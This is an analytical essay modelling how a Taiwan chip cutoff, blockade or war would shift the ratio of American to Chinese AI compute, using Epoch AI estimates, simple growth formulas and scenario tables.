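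*The Chain of Peace* (Pham and Scholten, 2026) raises the possibility that dependence on ASML's machines could help deter a war over Taiwan. For AI chips, this would work only if Beijing thought that China, and not just America, would lose production. A blockade that never became a war might not cause that loss, because European and Asian governments could be slow to give up their countries' sales to China.

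### Is China more exposed overall?

Epoch's finding that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States seems to contradict all this. It comes from Daniel Carey's October 2026 study, *China is more exposed to semiconductor supply-chain disruptions than the US*, which models a shock to Taiwan and a decoupling of supply chains.

Carey traces chips through input-output tables, which show how much each industry buys from every other. Suppose chips make up 10% of the cost of electronics, and electronics make up 20% of the cost of a car. Chips then account for 2% of the car's cost, even if the carmaker never buys one directly. Adding up all such chains gives an industry's total dependence on chips, and repeating this for every industry gives a figure for the country.

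China unsurprisingly comes out worse on this measure. Rabobank's *Mapping global supply chains* places China at the downstream end of the chip industry, where factories build chips into finished goods. Without Taiwanese chips, many of those factories would lack the parts they need to make phones and computers. Forecasts of the total damage from a war also show China losing more than the United States. One published by Insurance Journal (2026) puts first-year losses at 11% of GDP for China, 6.6% for the United States, and 23% for South Korea, even though South Korea would hardly be a party to the dispute.

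The 2.7 figure is a poor guide to AI partly because input-output tables sort goods by industry, which puts a processor for training AI models in the same category as a chip for a washing machine. Even separating semiconductors from other electronics is fairly new, according to an OECD paper, *Vulnerabilities in the semiconductor supply chain*. National accounts also treat a data center's servers as investment, like a building, rather than as an input to the services it sells. Unless an analyst corrects for this, a cloud company that spends tens of billions of dollars a year on Taiwanese chips can appear to use hardly any.

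So the 2.7 figure is compatible with America's AI industry losing far more chips than China's. A deep recession might still hurt China's AI companies by reducing their funding. Epoch AI finds that China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do, so they have little revenue of their own to cover their expenses. But the same crisis would frighten the investors who pay for American data centers, and it isn't obvious which country's AI companies would run short of money first.

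## Would the compute gap narrow or widen?

America would lose far more chips than China in a cutoff, but that doesn't settle which country would be hurt more. "Hurt more" can mean losing a larger share of the compute a country would otherwise have had:

share lost = 1 − (compute with the cutoff ÷ compute without it)

It can also mean ending up behind, which for the United States would require:

American compute ÷ Chinese compute < 1

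People who warn about America's dependence on Taiwan tend to give evidence for the first but conclude the second. An example shows how much the two differ. The rough arithmetic from here on combines Epoch AI's estimates in ways that Epoch has not.

Epoch AI estimated that Google held about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, roughly a quarter of the world's compute, so the world had about 20 million. At 2.5 times growth it would have 50 million by the end of 2026, with 36 million in the United States (72%) and 5 million in China (10%). Suppose a cutoff then lasts all of 2027:

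| | End of 2027 without a cutoff | With a cutoff | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 90 million | 36 million | 60% |
| China | 9 million | 6 million | 33% |
| Compute gap | 10 | 6 | |

The American row assumes another year of 2.5 times growth if there is no cutoff, and no new chips if there is one. China makes 1 million H100-equivalents in either case. Without a cutoff, it also buys 3 million H200s, the volume McGuire considered.

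In this example the United States loses nearly twice as large a share and is still six times ahead. The two meanings are linked by a simple formula:

gap with cutoff = gap without cutoff × (1 − American share lost) ÷ (1 − Chinese share lost)

A cutoff therefore always shifts the compute ratio against the country that loses the larger share of its compute, compared with a world without a cutoff. Whether that country falls behind depends on how much compute it had relative to the other at the start.

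It is hard to find assumptions under which China loses the larger share. China would have to be expecting 9 million H100-equivalents of foreign chips in 2027, about ten times what Huawei made in 2026. The American loss could also exceed 60%. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, estimates that capacity has grown by a factor of 3.3 a year since 2022, which would make the American loss 70%. Newer chips are also especially good at running AI agents. Epoch AI finds that the world's capacity to run agents grew by a factor of 4.6 in a year, so a one-year freeze could leave American companies able to run 78% fewer agents than they otherwise could.

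### Does it matter that China would lose foreign chips too?

*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that it's unclear which country would come out ahead. Both rely heavily on Taiwan, and in a war Washington would almost certainly stop selling chips to China and crack down on smuggling. Blablová and Rahman of Epoch AI found that Alibaba, ByteDance, Baidu and DeepSeek still relied mainly on Nvidia, which supports the premise that China is dependent too.

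The example above partly supports this. If China somehow kept its three million H200s while America got nothing, the gap would be 4 instead of 6 after one year, and about 2 instead of 4.5 after three. China's loss of foreign chips would therefore protect much of the American lead.

But a cutoff can't take away chips that Washington has already blocked. If export controls kept all foreign chips out of China in 2027, a cutoff would cost China nothing and would narrow the gap from 15 to 6. Tighter controls weaken the LessWrong argument, and the controls have become much tighter since November.

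### What it would take to hold the ratio

A gap of 6 is also smaller than today's 7.2. To see what America would need to prevent this, call the two countries' stocks A and C, the compute they add in a year a and c, and the share of old chips that wears out w. A year later the ratio is:

((1 − w)A + a) ÷ ((1 − w)C + c)

If chips wear out at the same rate in both countries, the ratio of American to Chinese compute falls exactly when the ratio of their new additions is lower than the ratio of their existing stocks. To hold a ratio of 7.2, America must add 7.2 H100-equivalents for every one that China adds.

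| Starting ratio | Chinese additions in a year | American additions needed | As a share of Nvidia's 2026 output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.2 | 0.5 million (Huawei without foreign memory) | 3.6 million | 16% |
| 7.2 | 0.88 million (Huawei in 2026) | 6.3 million | 28% |
| 7.2 | 1.1 million (all Chinese designers) | 7.9 million | 34% |
| 14.2 | 0.88 million (Huawei in 2026) | 12.5 million | 54% |

Even 3.6 million is about as much as Arizona might yield from 10,000 wafers a month, once someone can package them there. So America could not maintain the ratio for the first year or two.

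The ratio of 14.2 in the last row is based on who owns the compute, not where it is located. Five American companies own 71% of the world's compute, and Chinese companies own about 5%. That comparison leaves out smuggled chips, and adding Epoch's median estimate of them lowers the ratio to just under 9.

China may have more smuggled chips than that. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) cites SemiAnalysis data showing that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up there. An H100 draws 700 watts, and Epoch AI assumes that a data center needs roughly twice the power of its chips, so 1.5 gigawatts would run about 1.1 million H100s, or more compute if the chips are newer. That is well above Epoch's median. If China has a million more H100-equivalents than Epoch estimates, the gap is already down to 6.

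Huawei's output could also be lower. In a Hudson Institute publication, Feith cites Institute for Progress estimates that Huawei would make 62,000 to 160,000 B300-equivalents in 2026, compared with 6.89 million for the United States. If so, the United States could maintain the ratio with 6% to 17% of its current production.

Holding the absolute difference steady is much easier, because America only has to add as much compute as China does. This could matter for policy because CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* describes an American strategy of choking off China's chips while widening the absolute gap, in the hope of being first to artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people). That strategy could be widening the absolute gap even as the ratio of American to Chinese compute fell.

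### One, three and five years after destruction

If a war destroyed Taiwan's factories, the effect on the compute gap would depend on how fast each country could build up production elsewhere. Estimates of the recovery time vary widely. The LessWrong post cites a report estimating that other chipmakers would need 20 months to catch up with TSMC, and a discussion of a scenario in which world processor production stays at early-2000s levels for perhaps 15 years.

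The table below therefore uses two simple paths for each country, starting from stocks at the end of 2026 of 36 million H100-equivalents for America and 5 million for China. On the slow path, China adds 1 million a year, close to what Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in 2028 with Chinese memory alone. On the fast path, China's additions double every year from 1.1 million in 2026 to 17.6 million in 2030, near the top of Epoch's optimistic range for Huawei. America either adds nothing, or adds 3.5 million in 2028 and doubles its additions every year after that.

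| American additions | Chinese additions | Gap after 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Slow | 6.0 | 4.5 | 3.6 |
| None | Fast | 5.0 | 1.8 | 0.5 |
| Doubling from 2028 | Slow | 6.0 | 5.8 | 8.9 |
| Doubling from 2028 | Fast | 5.0 | 2.3 | 1.2 |

The compute gap narrows in all four cases for the first three years, but the range of possible outcomes after that is wide. China overtakes the United States in only one case, near the end of 2030. That case assumes America fails to rebuild for four years while China's chip industry does about as well as anyone expects.

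The American rebuilding path is ambitious because it has the United States adding 28 million H100-equivalents a year by 2031, nearly as many as the whole world added in 2026, without Chinese supplies. *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that American chipmakers get more than 5% of their equipment and materials from China, which also has some 90% of the rare earths needed to make chips. China's fast path is no safer, since it probably depends on foreign chipmaking tools that a war would cut off.

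Chip failures would worsen America's position if America added no new chips. If a tenth of each country's chips failed every year, the gap on China's slow path would be 3.0 after five years instead of 3.6, because newer chips would make up more of China's stock.

The LessWrong post also considers a war in which each side attacks the other's chip plants. If neither country could make any more chips, the ratio would stay at about 7.

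### A short blockade

A six-month blockade would probably leave the gap wider than it is today. Suppose it began in January 2027, and deliveries then resumed at their old rate and grew as before, but six months late. American companies would lose more than a third of their expected compute and end the year with 57 million H100-equivalents. China would have about 7 million. American companies would then have about 8 times as much compute as China, compared with 10 times without the blockade.

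A deal to end the blockade might do more damage than the blockade. The LessWrong post suggests that Beijing could bargain with Taiwan's chip production, and that Washington might loosen export controls or even give China access to technology from TSMC or ASML. Under the 7.2 rule, each extra million H100-equivalents for China would offset 7.2 million for America. A government that didn't think AI was especially important could easily accept such a deal.

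### If the war also stopped Korean memory

Losing South Korea's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) would make little difference to America in the first year, because without Taiwan there would be few processors to attach it to. But once American plants could package chips, the loss would stall the rebuilding path in the table unless Nvidia switched to slower memory or found enough HBM elsewhere.

China would lose less, since Huawei already gets little new foreign memory, but it would lose the chance to smuggle more. Epoch calculates that if Huawei could smuggle ten times its domestic HBM supply in 2028, its output would rise from just under 1 million H100-equivalents to 11 million. But Epoch considers smuggling on that scale implausible because it would cost over $40 billion.

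So a wider war could hurt the American side more than one confined to Taiwan would, at least where memory is concerned. H100-equivalents understate what China's memory makers contribute, because running a large model often depends more on memory speed than on raw calculation. Epoch expects Huawei's 2028 output to equal 2.8 million H100s in total memory bandwidth, which is still only 3.2% of Nvidia's.

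### If China captured working factories

A cutoff could add to China's compute only if China captured Taiwan's chip plants. The plants would still need foreign parts and servicing, as well as skilled staff. According to the LessWrong post, much of TSMC's edge reportedly lies in its engineers and in knowledge that only a few of them hold. The post doubts that China could win their cooperation or train replacements after a war, so it doesn't expect China to benefit much.

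Memory would also limit what China could do with the factories. In Epoch's forecast for 2028, Nvidia has 11 times as much usable HBM as Huawei and gets 9 times as much compute from each gigabyte of it. If China could run TSMC's plants perfectly and make processors as good as Nvidia's, perhaps from masks it found there, it would match Nvidia's compute per gigabyte but still have only an eleventh of the memory. Its output in 2028 would be about 9 million H100-equivalents instead of 1 million.

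If America added nothing, this would bring the gap down to 2.4 by the end of 2028, compared with about 5 if the factories were destroyed. But this estimate assumes no sabotage, no shortage of parts and a willing workforce, and even then China would not have caught up within two years. More likely, China would get some older chips out of the plants for a while.

### How far does compute decide the contest?

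So far, Chinese models have been much closer to American ones than the compute gap would suggest. America has 7.2 times as much compute as China. At a growth rate of 2.5 times a year, that puts China a little over two years behind, with about as much compute as America had in late 2024. But Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, estimates that American labs lead by six to nine months. The Stanford report that Futurism describes found that the top American model was only 2.7% ahead in rankings of model quality in March 2026.

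After a cutoff, the gap between American and Chinese models could shrink faster than the gap in compute, because China can copy American advances. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes a Chinese plan, which some observers call "fast follow," in which China would accept having less compute for about ten years and use smuggled chips and stolen advances to keep its models only a year or two behind. A cutoff would leave China with fewer new American advances to copy, but it would also slow the American models China is trying to catch.

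Another reason is that American companies divide their compute among many projects. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* puts OpenAI's share of the world's compute at only 5% to 10%, and describes a scenario in which China devotes two-thirds of its own compute to a single national project. After a one-year cutoff, that project would have 4 million H100-equivalents, in the same range as OpenAI's 2.5 to 5 million if those shares still hold. China could match a leading American lab this way even with a sixth of America's total compute. It is still a long way from having such a project. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2, the world's largest. The US government could also pool American compute in an emergency.

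Some evidence suggests that compute matters more than the small gap between models implies. Brookings reports that a lack of compute is holding back Chinese labs, especially startups. Ahmed (2026) writes in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could end up as much as nine months behind as export controls tighten and American labs crack down on distillation, the practice of training one model on another's answers. DeepSeek briefly matched the best American model in February 2025, so the American lead may have grown. If so, it would be hard to tell whether export controls or the crackdown on distillation was responsible, because both tightened at the same time.

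Compute also determines how much a country can use its models. RAND predicted in 2025 that China would match American models that year, but argued that having more chips would still give America an advantage in transforming its economy. A country with six times the compute can run about six times as many copies of an equally good model, even if it hasn't bought a chip in a year.

War games offer a little evidence about what might happen. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games of Intelligence Rising held between 2020 and 2024, in which players act as governments and AI companies racing to build radically transformative AI. When players used force before the endgame, it was mostly over Taiwan, but Taiwan did not determine the outcome. In these games, disruptions to the chip supply slowed AI progress without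 stopping it and made the world less stable.

The game's findings prove very little because they are the reflections of three facilitators, and how much a lost chip supply slows each side depends largely on the game's rules. For example, players can't discover that a real packaging plant takes three years to build unless someone has written that into the game.

The biggest uncertainty is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. Rhodium Group considers it central to the debate over American technology controls. If it works, the compute a country already has could matter more than the chips it can still buy. Over a year of the cutoff, American labs could run AI systems as researchers on 36 million H100-equivalents, compared with China's 6 million. A discovery that doubled the efficiency of American models would raise the American lead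 in effective compute from sixfold to twelvefold if the labs kept it secret, but leave it at sixfold if China copied it.

Anthropic thinks democracies could have a commanding lead by 2028 if they tighten chip controls and stop Chinese labs from distilling their models. It competes with those labs, so it has an interest in both policies. A frozen stock of chips might also not be enough. Automated AI researchers need compute to run and more for their experiments, and they would compete for it with paying customers. AI progress has always come alongside rapid growth in compute, so nobody knows how well it would continue if compute stopped growing. A cutoff might come too late to help China if American labs were already far into AI self-improvement, but those labs could lose most of their advantage if they still needed another year or two of new chips to get there.
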